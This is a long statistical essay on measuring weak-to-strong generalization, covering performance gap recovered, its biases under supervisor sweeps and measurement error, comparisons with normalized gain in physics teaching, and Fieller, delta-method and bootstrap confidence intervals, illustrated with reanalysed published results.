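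A student performing worse than its supervisor does not prove that the supervisor's labels were close to chance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this outcome for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, in experiments where the supervisor labeled a different kind of data than it was trained on.

Training perhaps ten students on the same near-chance labels and plotting every result would test the conjecture. Retraining the supervisor each time would test something different, because the labels would change too. Until someone runs this test, a PGR from a single student with a supervisor below about 55 per cent deserves little trust, however small its standard error.

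### Testing whether the supervisor beats chance

A supervisor that scores 51 per cent on a balanced yes/no task may be no better than chance. The test is to calculate how often a guesser would score at least that well. A guesser's score has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a guesser would score 51 per cent or better about 27 per cent of the time. With 10,000 questions, it would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

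A supervisor's score is significantly above chance (50 per cent) at the usual 5 per cent level if it is at least 52.6 per cent on 1,000 questions, or 51.2 per cent on 5,000. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching that level, the test needs about 620 questions if the supervisor's true accuracy is 55 per cent, 3,900 if it is 52 per cent, and 15,500 if it is 51 per cent.

If several items share a passage, the test should use Miller's larger standard error for grouped questions. Researchers who test many supervisors should also expect some false passes, because on average one in 20 supervisors that are guessing will pass.

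On four-way multiple choice, guessing scores 25 per cent. On an unbalanced task, the baseline is the score from always choosing the more common answer. Hase and colleagues give this as 53.9 per cent for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers often measure how well an agent generalises by subtracting its score on new levels of a game from its score on its training levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent that scores at chance on both has a gap of zero, the same as one that generalises perfectly.

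In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues for reporting a measured random floor, which is the score of an agent that picks its actions at random on the same levels under the same test conditions. In the game Heist, trained agents completed about 29 per cent of new levels, while random play completed about 32 per cent. After longer training under a different set-up, the agents scored 6.94 on familiar levels and 3.00 on new ones, compared with 3.54 and 3.15 for random play. The gap between familiar and new levels had grown, but performance on new levels was still indistinguishable from chance.

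Keshari also separates "not distinguishable from the floor" from "equivalent to the floor". The second label requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and the Heist agents in the shorter runs did not meet this requirement. The same distinction applies to a supervisor that scores 51 per cent on 1,000 questions. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 48 to 54, so the test shows neither that the supervisor beats chance nor that it is at chance. Even if a supervisor scored exactly 50 per cent, it would take about 1,700 questions to show that it was within 2 points of chance.

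Keshari tests for scores both above and below random play, because some agents scored reliably below it. A supervisor can also score reliably below 50 per cent, in which case its labels carry information but lead the student towards the wrong answers.

The closest counterpart to a random floor in a weak-to-strong experiment would be a student trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the supervisor's mix of answers but breaks their connection to the questions, so the student's accuracy can't come from the supervisor's answers to particular questions. Suppose that in the first example, where the supervisor scores 52 per cent and the student 71, students trained on shuffled labels average 68. Their PGR would be 0.42, and only 3 of the original student's 19 points of apparent gain would be due to the match between the supervisor's labels and the questions.

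## Comparing supervisors of different strength

To find out how much the supervisor matters, researchers can run a supervisor sweep, which repeats one experiment with supervisors of different accuracy while keeping the student model and its ceiling the same. The obvious plot has supervisor accuracy W on the horizontal axis and PGR on the vertical axis. But W appears twice in the formula for PGR, so part of the curve's shape comes from the formula.

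### Two invented sweeps

The ceiling in both sweeps is 90 per cent. In one, the student reaches 80 per cent with every supervisor. In the other, it always scores 2 percentage points above its supervisor.

| Supervisor accuracy W (%) | Gap D (points) | PGR if the student always scores 80 | PGR if the student always gains 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 38 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
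| 75 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 85 | 5 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 88 | 2 | −4.00 | 1.00 |

The student is equally accurate with every supervisor in the falling curve, but someone who saw only that curve might conclude that better supervisors harm the student. In the rising curve, the student always scores 2 points above its supervisor, although it appears to learn far more from good supervisors than from poor ones.

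Rearranging the formula gives the student's accuracy for any PGR:

S = PGR × C + (1 − PGR) × W

If PGR is 0.5 with every supervisor, each extra point of supervisor accuracy raises the student's accuracy by half a point. If PGR is 0.1 throughout, each extra point raises it by 0.9 points. The choice of supervisor can therefore matter even when the PGR curve is flat. A flat curve means that the student closes the same share of the gap with each supervisor, and the lower that share is, the more the student's accuracy depends on the supervisor's.

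PGR rises with W only where the student gains more than (1 − PGR) points for each extra point of supervisor accuracy. So if C is fixed and PGR stays below 1, a rising curve implies that the student's accuracy is also rising. A falling curve can occur whether the student's accuracy is rising or falling. For example, with C at 90, if W goes from 60 to 75 and S from 75 to 80, PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.33 although the student is 5 points better.

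The absolute gain and PGR can also change in opposite directions. If the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that gains 6 points over a supervisor at 60 per cent has a PGR of 0.2, but the same student has a PGR of 0.6 when it gains 3 points over a supervisor at 85 per cent.

### A false correlation from measurement error

The formula would shape the curve even if every accuracy were measured exactly. Measurement error in W also distorts the curve, because the same error moves a point along both axes.

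Suppose a team trains five supervisors, each with a true accuracy of 75 per cent. The student's accuracy is always 80 and the ceiling is 90, so the true PGR is 0.33 in every case. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of W is about 1.9 points, so one supervisor might score 73 and another 77. Even if the team knew S and C exactly, it would calculate a PGR of 0.41 for the supervisor at 73 and 0.23 for the one at 77. A plot of PGR against W would show PGR falling as supervisors improve, although all five are equally accurate.

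In a plot of PGR against W, an error that makes W too high moves a point to the right and, if PGR is below 1, also moves it down. Absolute gain has the same problem, since overstating W understates S − W by the same amount. A plot of S against W avoids it because W isn't used to calculate the value on the vertical axis.

Test error matters more when the supervisors are close in accuracy. The accuracies of the five supervisors in the invented sweeps have a standard deviation of 14 points. A typical test error of 1.5 points would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance in their measured accuracies, so it would have little effect on the overall trend. If the supervisors' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same error would account for 36 per cent. The error matters most when researchers compare several training runs of one supervisor, or several models of similar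 quality, especially near the ceiling, where each point of error changes PGR most.

If they still want to plot PGR against W, they can remove the false correlation by splitting the test set:

1. Divide the test questions at random into two halves, keeping questions about the same passage together.
2. Measure W on one half and use it only for the horizontal axis.
3. Measure W, S and C on the other half and calculate PGR from those.
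4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two slopes.

A supervisor that scores well by chance on one half is no more likely to do so on the other, so the errors on the two axes are now independent. However, each estimate is less precise because it uses half as many questions. With 1,000 questions in total, the standard error of a 75 per cent accuracy rises from 1.4 points to 1.9 on each half. Random error on the horizontal axis will still tend to flatten a real trend.

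The split does nothing about the formula itself, so a student that always scores 80 would still produce a falling curve.

### Rereading the 2023 results

Burns and colleagues varied both the supervisor and the student, using models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their results therefore contain trends across supervisors and trends across students. Changing the student changes C while W stays fixed. They plotted accuracy beside PGR, so readers can check one against the other. The table covers plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

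| Tasks | PGR with larger supervisors | PGR with larger students | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Rises | Rises, often above 0.5 for the largest | Above the supervisor's in almost every case |
| Chess | Rises from near zero to above 0.4 when the supervisor is close to the student in size | Falls | Flat with the smallest supervisors |
| Reward modelling (predicting which reply people prefer) | Usually about 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | Roughly constant | Slightly above the supervisor's |

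Their most basic finding, that students usually outperform their supervisors, still holds when the measure changes, because a positive PGR means the student outperformed its supervisor whenever C is above W.

The language results also hold up well. If a larger student has a higher ceiling and closes a larger share of the gap, it must be more accurate. The rise in PGR with larger supervisors likewise implies more accurate students. These inferences strictly hold only for a single task, and the published PGRs are medians over 22 tasks, so the accuracy curves are safer evidence. PGR can't establish that students outperform good supervisors by more points than they outperform poor ones.

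In chess, PGR rose from near zero to above 0.4 as the supervisors approached the student in size. In the invented sweep, PGR also rises from 0.05 to 0.40 as W goes from 52 to 85, even though the gain stays at 2 points. The chess trend might therefore reflect larger gains or just smaller gaps, and we can only tell which from the accuracies.

The fall in PGR with larger chess students can also come from a higher ceiling rather than lower accuracy. Suppose the supervisor solves 30 per cent of puzzles and every student solves 40 per cent. If a larger student's ceiling is 80 per cent instead of 50, PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.2 even though accuracy is the same. This is roughly what happened with the smallest supervisors, where accuracy was flat. Burns and colleagues describe the curves as concave and suggest that accuracy may eventually fall as students grow. The results show that plain training on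 weak labels failed to bring out most of the larger models' extra chess ability. Accuracy would have to fall to show that larger students learn less from weak labels than smaller ones do.

Burns and colleagues used the chess trend to motivate bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. They reasoned that several small steps should work better than one big step because PGR was high when the supervisor and student were close in size. This reasoning is a little shaky, since a high PGR over a narrow gap may amount to very few points of accuracy, and the final student's accuracy depends on the points gained at each step. But bootstrapping did improve accuracy on chess. With two intermediate models, the final student's accuracy kept rising as its size increased, whereas without bootstrapping it levelled off. In preliminary experiments,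 bootstrapping produced only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The poor result for reward modelling still holds. The plotted accuracies span only about 12 percentage points, so a PGR of 0.1 corresponds to a gain of at most about one point. On a test of 5,000 comparisons, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, which makes any trend in such small gains hard to detect.

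Better supervisors still help in reward modelling, even though PGR is steady. If PGR stays at 0.1, a supervisor that is 5 points better produces a student that is 4.5 points better. The student's accuracy depends most on the supervisor's in reward modelling, which is nearly the opposite of what a flat line suggests.

### Why one team switched to accuracy

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) calculated PGR for three supervisors in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* and decided that its variation between them did "not provide meaningful insights". They put the PGRs in an appendix and used test accuracy in the main text, saying accuracy gave a more detailed picture. They didn't explain further, but their results show why the variation in PGR was uninformative.

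The student was Llama2-70b, and the supervisors were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. In the first method, the student was trained on all of a supervisor's worked solutions to maths problems. In the alternative method, the student was given four of the supervisor's solutions as examples and answered the training questions itself. It was then fine-tuned mainly on solutions to the questions on which the two models agreed.

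The table compares training on all the labels with the best version of the selective method. Some of the MATH accuracies are calculated from the reported PGRs, which imply a ceiling of 17.8 per cent. The ceiling on GSM8K was about 72 per cent.

| Task and supervisor | W (%) | S, all labels (%) | PGR | S, selective (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 0.08 | 60.12 | 0.75 |
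| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 0.22 | 63.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 0.15 | 68.39 | 0.71 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 4.4 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | −0.26 | 15.6 | 0.65 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 13.6 | 14.4 | 0.19 | 14.8 | 0.29 |

(For the selective method with Gemma-2b on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues report a PGR of 0.757, but their accuracies give 0.747.)

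On GSM8K, the selective method's PGR varies little and in no clear order, while student accuracy rises steadily with supervisor accuracy. From Gemma to Mistral, supervisor accuracy rises by 34.3 points and student accuracy by 8.3, so the student gains about 0.24 points for each point the supervisor gains. A constant PGR of about 0.75 would produce almost exactly this ratio. Yang and colleagues concluded from the accuracies that better supervisors help the strong model recover more of its reasoning ability. Ranking the three students by PGR would have put the one trained with Mistral last, although it was the most accurate.

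PGR also gives a misleading ranking when the student trains on all the labels. The student gained 3.9 points on Gemma and only 1.8 on Mistral, yet PGR was higher with Mistral because the gap was 12.4 points, compared with 46.8 with Gemma.

The selective results on MATH resemble the invented sweep in which the student always scores 80. Student accuracy stays between 14.0 and 15.6 per cent, a difference of 8 questions out of 500, which is well within sampling error. PGR still falls from 0.72 to 0.29, mostly because the supervisor improves from 4.4 to 13.6 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues added training examples for Gemma and Mistral after agreement between the models left too few examples.

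PGR still worked for comparing methods with the same supervisor, and in all six cases the selective method won on both measures.

### Normalized gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have argued for decades about a ratio with the same form. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, surveyed 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students who took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. He divided each class's average improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

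Normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

In normalized gain, the score before instruction takes the place of W, the score after takes the place of S, and the ceiling is always 100 per cent. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that goes from 44 to 63 per cent. The class has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalized gain is 0.34.

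Hake wanted to compare teaching methods across classes that started with very different knowledge. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalized gain of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. To justify using normalized gain, he calculated how strongly three possible outcome measures correlated with the starting score.

| Outcome | Correlation with starting score |
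|---|---|
| Score after the course | +0.55 |
| Gain in percentage points | −0.49 |
| Normalized gain | +0.02 |

Classes with higher starting scores also had higher final scores but gained fewer points, while normalized gain was almost unrelated to starting score. Hake took this as a reason to use normalized gain as a rough measure of a course's effectiveness.

Other researchers have disputed whether the independence holds in general. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) reports that individual studies often find sizable correlations. Coletta and Phillips found a correlation of 0.63 in 38 classes at seven institutions. But *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), which covered about 50,000 students and roughly ten times as many institutions, found no significant correlation between class averages after adjusting for the test and the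 teaching method.

By contrast, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) concluded in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* that normalized gain favours groups with high starting scores. They analysed 4,551 students in 89 courses using both normalized gain and Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the scores. The two measures led to different conclusions about learning and equity. They also cite Marx and Cummings, who had found a bias towards low starting scores when calculating normalized gain for individual students.

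A correlation alone can't show that the measure is biased, because better-prepared students may really learn more. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) reports that Coletta and colleagues similarly argued that studies could wrongly blame the starting score if they left out other predictors of learning, such as scientific reasoning ability.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the positive correlations. An overstated starting score lowers normalized gain, just as an overstated W lowers PGR, so error would lower the correlation. It would also affect individual students' results more than class averages. Linked errors are an old problem in education research. Nissen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Furby's advice that researchers with questions about gain scores would usually do better to "frame their questions in other ways".

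Hake's defence of normalized gain doesn't carry over to PGR. It relied on the observation that physics classes, on average, closed a similar share of the gap between their starting score and 100, whatever that score was. In weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks and chess, PGR rose with the supervisor's size. The ceilings also differ, because Hake's was a perfect score, known in advance and the same for every class, while C is a measured accuracy that changes with the student model and its training.

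The starting scores also mean different things. A physics class's score before the course measures what those same students knew, so its closest counterpart is the strong model's zero-shot baseline Z rather than W, which is a different model's score.

Some physics researchers have moved towards analysing the scores directly. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) describes work that used a large set of matched tests to model students' final scores as a function of their starting scores. The equivalent for a supervisor sweep is to plot S against W, with reference lines at S = W and at the ceiling. A student that always scores 80 then appears as a horizontal line, and one that always scores 2 points above its supervisor appears as a line parallel to S = W.

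## Putting a confidence interval on the ratio

Repeating a weak-to-strong experiment from the start would give a different PGR, even with the same models and the same recipe. Four things vary:

- **The test questions.**
- **The supervisor's training run.** A supervisor retrained with another random seed, or on another half of the data, has a different accuracy and makes different mistakes, so the student gets different labels.
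- **The student's training run** on a given set of labels.
- **The ceiling model's training run.**

An interval over test items covers only the first of the four sources of variation. It describes how PGR would change if researchers tested the same three trained models on other questions. To judge whether a training method works, researchers need an interval that covers all four.

Guo and Yang's two Mistral-7B runs on HellaSwag scored 89.4 and 90.2 per cent. This 0.8-point gap suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.6 points, though two runs are too few to estimate it precisely. Combined with a sampling error of 0.4 points on 5,000 questions, this gives a total of about 0.7 points. Doubling the number of questions would only reduce the total to about 0.65, because more questions don't reduce the variation between runs.

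When a retrained supervisor happens to be more accurate, its student usually is too, so W and S vary together. Researchers therefore have to train a new student for each supervisor run and keep the two accuracies as a pair. If they retrain the supervisor but reuse the old student's score, they will misjudge how much PGR varies.

The three models' results should also be analysed together, question by question, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its method puts critiques of weak models' mistakes into a strong model's prompt. Because the strong model isn't retrained and its answers were generated without random sampling, Wu and colleagues estimated uncertainty over test items only. On MATH, the method scored 84.0 ± 0.9 per cent and its best rival 83.2 ± 1.0. Treating the scores as independent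 would give a p-value of about 0.24, but Wu and colleagues compared the methods question by question and got 0.018.

### An approximate standard error

The delta method treats PGR as a straight-line function of the three accuracies over the range of their errors. Call the errors e_S, e_W and e_C. By the sensitivities given earlier for near-peer supervisors, the error in PGR is approximately

[e_S − (1 − PGR) × e_W − PGR × e_C] / D

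Squaring this and averaging over repeated experiments gives the variance. If the three errors are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and

SE(PGR) = √(SE_S² + (1 − PGR)² × SE_W² + PGR² × SE_C²) / D

where SE_S, SE_W and SE_C are the standard errors of the three accuracies. If all three equal s, this becomes

SE(PGR) = (s/D) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

The square root in the standard error formula is 1.22 when PGR is 0.5 and 1.41 when PGR is 0 or 1. If s is 1 point and PGR is 0.5, the standard error of PGR is 0.04 for a gap of 30 points and 0.61 for a gap of 2 points.

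Dividing the student's standard error by D ignores the errors in W and C, and gives a standard error for the PGR that is 18 to 29 per cent too small when the PGR is between 0 and 1. The ± 0.042 in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* appears to have been calculated this way. Putting S − W and C − W into a textbook formula for the ratio of two independent quantities gives a standard error that is 29 per cent too large at a PGR of 0.5, because both differences contain W and so are not independent.

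When all three models answer the same questions, the paired calculation is just as simple. Score each model 1 or 0 on each question and compute

student − (1 − PGR) × supervisor − PGR × ceiling

The ratio's standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of questions, then divided by D as a fraction. If questions share passages, the calculation should use Miller's grouped standard error instead. The table applies the calculation to an invented test of 1,000 questions with W at 60 per cent, S at 75 and C at 90.

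| Models that answer correctly | Questions | Value for each question |
|---|---|---|
| All three, or none | 600 | 0 |
| Student and ceiling | 180 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling only | 140 | −0.5 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 40 | −1 |
| Student only | 20 | 1 |
| Supervisor and student | 10 | 0.5 |
| Supervisor only | 10 | −0.5 |

The 600 questions on which the models agree contribute nothing. The standard deviation of the values is 0.38, which gives a standard error for PGR of 0.040, compared with 0.055 from the formula for independent errors. To get the same precision from independent tests, researchers would need about 1,860 questions for each model.

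If the three accuracies have equal standard errors and every pair has the same correlation ρ, accounting for the shared test items multiplies the ratio's standard error by √(1 − ρ). Readers can't calculate ρ from published accuracies alone, so those who have nothing else must use the formula that treats the accuracies as independent. That formula usually overstates the uncertainty from sampling test items. If the researchers trained each model only once, it also leaves out other sources of uncertainty, such as variation between training runs.

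The delta method works only when the error in D is small compared with D. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because the denominator occasionally falls so close to zero that the ratio becomes enormous. In practice this hardly matters if the denominator is many standard errors from zero. After simulating several kinds of interval, Franz recommends the delta method only where the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. For PGR, that means a gap of more than three standard errors.

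Franz also warns against calculating a ratio for each subject and then averaging the ratios, a common habit in psychology. The equivalent here is to calculate PGR for each seed and report the mean. A single seed with an unusually small gap can dominate that mean. Collecting more data can even make the interval less reliable, because the interval narrows around a biased value. It is safer to average W, S and C over the runs and then divide once.

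### The Fieller interval

Fieller's method, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s, never divides by the gap. Take any candidate value r for the true PGR. If r is correct, the quantity

(S − W) − r(C − W)

would be zero without measurement error. With independent errors, its standard error is √(SE_S² + (1 − r)² × SE_W² + r² × SE_C²). If the quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, r stays in the 95 per cent set, and otherwise it goes. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that for normally distributed data the set has exactly the coverage it claims. They take the cut-off from Student's t-distribution, but with thousands of test questions that is 1.96.

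The values 0 and 1 are easy to check by hand. The confidence set contains 0 when the student's accuracy does not differ significantly from its supervisor's, and it contains 1 when the student's accuracy does not differ significantly from the ceiling.

Nobody has to test every r in turn. Write G for the absolute gain S − W, V_G and V_D for the variances of G and D, and V_GD for their covariance. If the three accuracies are independent, V_GD is just SE_W². Squaring the test turns it into a quadratic inequality:

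A r² − 2B r + K ≤ 0

- A = D² − 1.96² × V_D
- B = G × D − 1.96² × V_GD
- K = G² − 1.96² × V_G

The limits are (B ± √(B² − AK)) / A. The set takes one of three shapes.

1. If A is positive, the set is an ordinary interval between the two limits. A is positive when the gap is more than 1.96 times its own standard error.
2. If A is negative and the square root exists, the set is everything outside the two limits, so it has two outer pieces that run to infinity.
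3. If A is negative and B² − AK is negative too, the set is the whole number line.

(A is also positive if the gap is significantly below zero, but then the supervisor beats the ceiling and a bounded interval is no help.)

Von Luxburg and Franz explain the shapes with a plot of the gap on the horizontal axis and the absolute gain on the vertical axis. The experiment is a point, and its PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty in both quantities. The Fieller set contains the slope of every line through the origin that touches the ellipse. If the ellipse lies wholly to one side of the vertical axis, those slopes form an ordinary interval. If it crosses the axis, some of the lines are nearly vertical, with huge positive or negative slopes. If it covers the origin, every line touches it, so the set contains every possible slope.

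All three shapes occur in the near-peer experiments discussed earlier. The table treats the accuracies as independent and ignores variation between training runs.

| Student | Gap D (points) | SE of the gap | PGR | 95% Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' best Llama 3 70B on GSM8K | 5.56 | 1.62 | 1.205 | 0.72 to 2.33 |
| Guo and Yang's Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, all labels | −0.3 | 0.62 | 9.3 | below −2.2 or above 2.0 |
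| The same model and task, filtered labels | −0.3 | 0.62 | −2.0 | any value |

The delta method would give an interval of 0.60 to 1.81 for Shi and colleagues' student. The Fieller interval extends much higher, because the true gap may be well below 5.56 points. The Fieller interval contains 1, so this test can't show that the student beat its ceiling, even without correcting for its selection as the best of 24 students.

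The HellaSwag student trained on all the labels is clearly worse than both the supervisor and the ceiling, so its confidence set excludes 0 and 1. But the sign of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is unknown, so PGR could be large and negative or large and positive. For the student trained on filtered labels, neither the gain nor the gap is distinguishable from zero, so the data do not constrain their ratio.

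Switching to a method that always gives two finite limits is not a safe way to avoid unbounded intervals. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that the true coverage of any such method may be far below its stated level. When the true gap is close to zero, the data are consistent with both a huge positive PGR and a huge negative one, and no finite interval covers both. *Ratios* reanalyses published data in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method put it below 10.

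Other fields with unreliable denominators give similar advice. In Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic differences as natural experiments, the denominator is a gene's effect on some trait. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* suggests that Fieller's intervals may be preferable when that effect is weak. In health economics, the usual ratio is extra cost per unit of extra health. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends plotting the joint uncertainty in extra cost and extra health when the extra health is near zero. The equivalent for a weak-to-strong experiment is a plot of the absolute gain against the gap.

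If the two accuracies are independent and each has standard error s, the confidence interval is bounded only when the gap between them exceeds 2.77s. For accuracies near 90 per cent on a 1,000-question test, that threshold is a little under 3 points. Both of Guo and Yang's narrow gaps on GSM8K were too small. One was 1.0 points and needed to exceed about 2.5, and the other was 1.6 points and needed to exceed about 1.9.

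The 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies if researchers publish a PGR only when its interval is bounded. The guarantee counts the unbounded sets, which easily contain the true ratio, and Franz points out that the coverage of the remaining intervals can be arbitrarily low. The unbounded results therefore belong in the results table, marked as unbounded.

The cut-off of 1.96 is too small if the standard errors come from a few complete repetitions of the experiment. The t-distribution gives 4.30 for three repetitions and 2.78 for five, so with three repetitions the gap must be more than 4.3 times its standard error for the interval to be bounded.

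### Resampling questions and runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. It can account for variation across questions and training runs at the same time, which is awkward to do with formulas.

1. Draw as many test questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keep all the models' results on each question together. If questions share a passage, draw whole passages.
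2. Draw supervisor runs with replacement. Each one brings the students trained on its labels, and a second draw chooses among those students.
3. Draw ceiling runs with replacement.
4. Average W, S and C over the sample and calculate PGR.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the PGRs.

Three students tested on 1,000 questions produce 3,000 answers, but they are only three training runs. It is important to treat runs as the units, because pooling the answers and resampling them individually would remove almost all the variation between runs from the interval.

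Three runs are also too few for the bootstrap to work well. Resampling three values understates their variance by a third on average. In Franz's simulations, bootstrap intervals covered the true ratio slightly less often than they should with fewer than 15 observations. Plotting each run's result and using the t-distribution for the interval is more honest with so few runs.

The denominator causes the more serious failure. For the HellaSwag student trained on filtered labels, the measured gap is −0.3 points with a standard error of 0.62. If the supervisor's and ceiling's errors are independent, about 31 per cent of resampled gaps will be positive. The resampled PGRs then jump between large negative and large positive values, and roughly one resample in a hundred has a gap of exactly zero, which leaves its PGR undefined. Software that drops the undefined cases will still print finite limits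 for the interval. Von Luxburg and Franz reject bootstrapping the ratio directly for this reason.

If more than about 2.5 per cent of the resampled gaps are at or below zero, a bounded 95 per cent interval is not justified.

In 1995, Hwang proposed a version of the bootstrap that avoids the problem. For each resample, it calculates (S − W) − PGR × (C − W), with PGR fixed at its value in the original data, and divides the result by its standard error. The absolute value that 95 per cent of these results stay within then replaces 1.96 in Fieller's calculation. The method can produce unbounded sets, and Franz found that it performed as well as Fieller's when samples were large enough. Its main advantage is with skewed data. An accuracy averaged over thousands of questions is close to normal unless it is very near 0 or 100 per cent, so for test items alone the ordinary Fieller interval is usually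 good enough.

A cruder option needs only separate intervals for the gain and the gap, and divides every value in the first by every value in the second. Von Luxburg and Franz show that two 97.5 per cent intervals combined this way cover the true ratio at least 95 per cent of the time. For a gain of 7.5 points over a gap of 15, with s at 1 point, the resulting interval is 0.24 to 0.90. Fieller's interval is narrower, at 0.34 to 0.66, because it accounts for the supervisor accuracy that the gain and the gap share.

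### The two ImageNet students

Burns and colleagues tested their image models on 10,000 photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points. The table adds error estimates to the earlier results for the two students of AlexNet, which itself scored 56.6 per cent.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy S (%) | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Ceiling accuracy C (%) | 63.7 | 74.9 |
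| Absolute gain (points) | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| SE of PGR | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 95% Fieller interval | 0.41 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.48 |

Both gaps are many standard errors wide, so the delta method and Fieller's method agree to within about 0.01.

The two PGRs differ by 0.16. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.090. But both are calculated from the same AlexNet accuracy, W, so an error in W moves them in the same direction and partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This lowers the standard error to 0.085. The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

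The absolute gains rank the students the other way. Subtracting one gain from the other cancels W and leaves the difference between the students' accuracies, which is 3.5 points with a standard error of 0.7, or about five standard errors from zero. There is therefore strong evidence that the ViT-B/8 student is the better classifier, but only borderline evidence that the ResNet-50 student closed a larger share of its gap.

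This calculation ignores two things that have opposite effects on the result. The first is that all the models were tested on the same photographs. If the correlation between every pair of models were 0.5, a paired calculation would put the difference in PGR at about 2.7 standard errors. The second is variation between training runs. If the students' and ceilings' accuracies varied with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the difference would fall to 1.3 standard errors without pairing. The variation may well be smaller here, since the students were simple linear classifiers on top of frozen models. A few repeated runs and the models' answers to individual photographs would be enough to estimate both effects.

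### Choosing the best checkpoint

None of these intervals account for choices made by looking at the test results, such as which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one stage of training) to report. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student is large, the student's true accuracy often rises at first and then drops as the student learns the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it has seen all the training data once. The best checkpoint can therefore be much better than the last one, but finding it requires true labels.

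On the language tasks, choosing the checkpoint with the best true test accuracy raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with using the final checkpoint, and by about 0.10 compared with the paper's standard rule of stopping on held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 0.05 compared with using the final checkpoint.

An inflation of 0.15 is nearly twice the standard error of the ResNet-50 student's PGR and almost five times that of the ViT-B/8 student's. Because the inflation is a bias, a larger test set won't remove it and will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Bootstrapping the chosen checkpoint won't remove it either.

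Part of the inflation is accuracy that the student really had and then lost. The rest is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Suppose ten checkpoints are all truly 80 per cent accurate, the test has 1,000 questions, and the results of any two checkpoints correlate at 0.8. The highest score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. That adds 0.03 to PGR when the gap is 30 points and 0.17 when it is 5.

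Choosing the checkpoint on one set of true labels and measuring it on another removes the gain from picking a checkpoint that scored well by luck. The student still benefits from true labels it shouldn't have, so the result estimates what perfect early stopping could achieve. To remove both effects, researchers have to choose the checkpoint using the supervisor's labels or fix the length of training in advance.

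The bias doesn't affect all methods equally, so it can distort comparisons. With large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing checkpoints by true labels instead of weak ones added about 0.15 to PGR for plain fine-tuning, but only about 0.05 for the method that rewards confidence. Choosing both methods' checkpoints by true labels therefore makes the confidence method's advantage look about 0.10 smaller than it would if both were chosen by weak labels. Using true labels for only one method makes the comparison invalid.

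Selecting the ceiling model's checkpoint on the test set has the opposite effect, because it inflates C and so lowers PGR. The ceiling model is allowed to use true labels, so choosing its checkpoint on a separate validation set fixes this.

### How many standard errors the gap should be

Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for a very similar ratio. In clinical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for a slower outcome, as cholesterol might for heart disease. Researchers want to know what proportion of a treatment's effect on the disease the surrogate accounts for. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* defines the proportion as

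1 − (effect remaining after adjustment for the surrogate) / (total effect)

PGR can be written in the same form, 1 − (C − S)/(C − W). The total effect corresponds to the gap, C − W, and the remaining effect to C − S, the part of the gap that the student failed to close. The medical ratio is undefined when the total effect is zero, and it can exceed 1.

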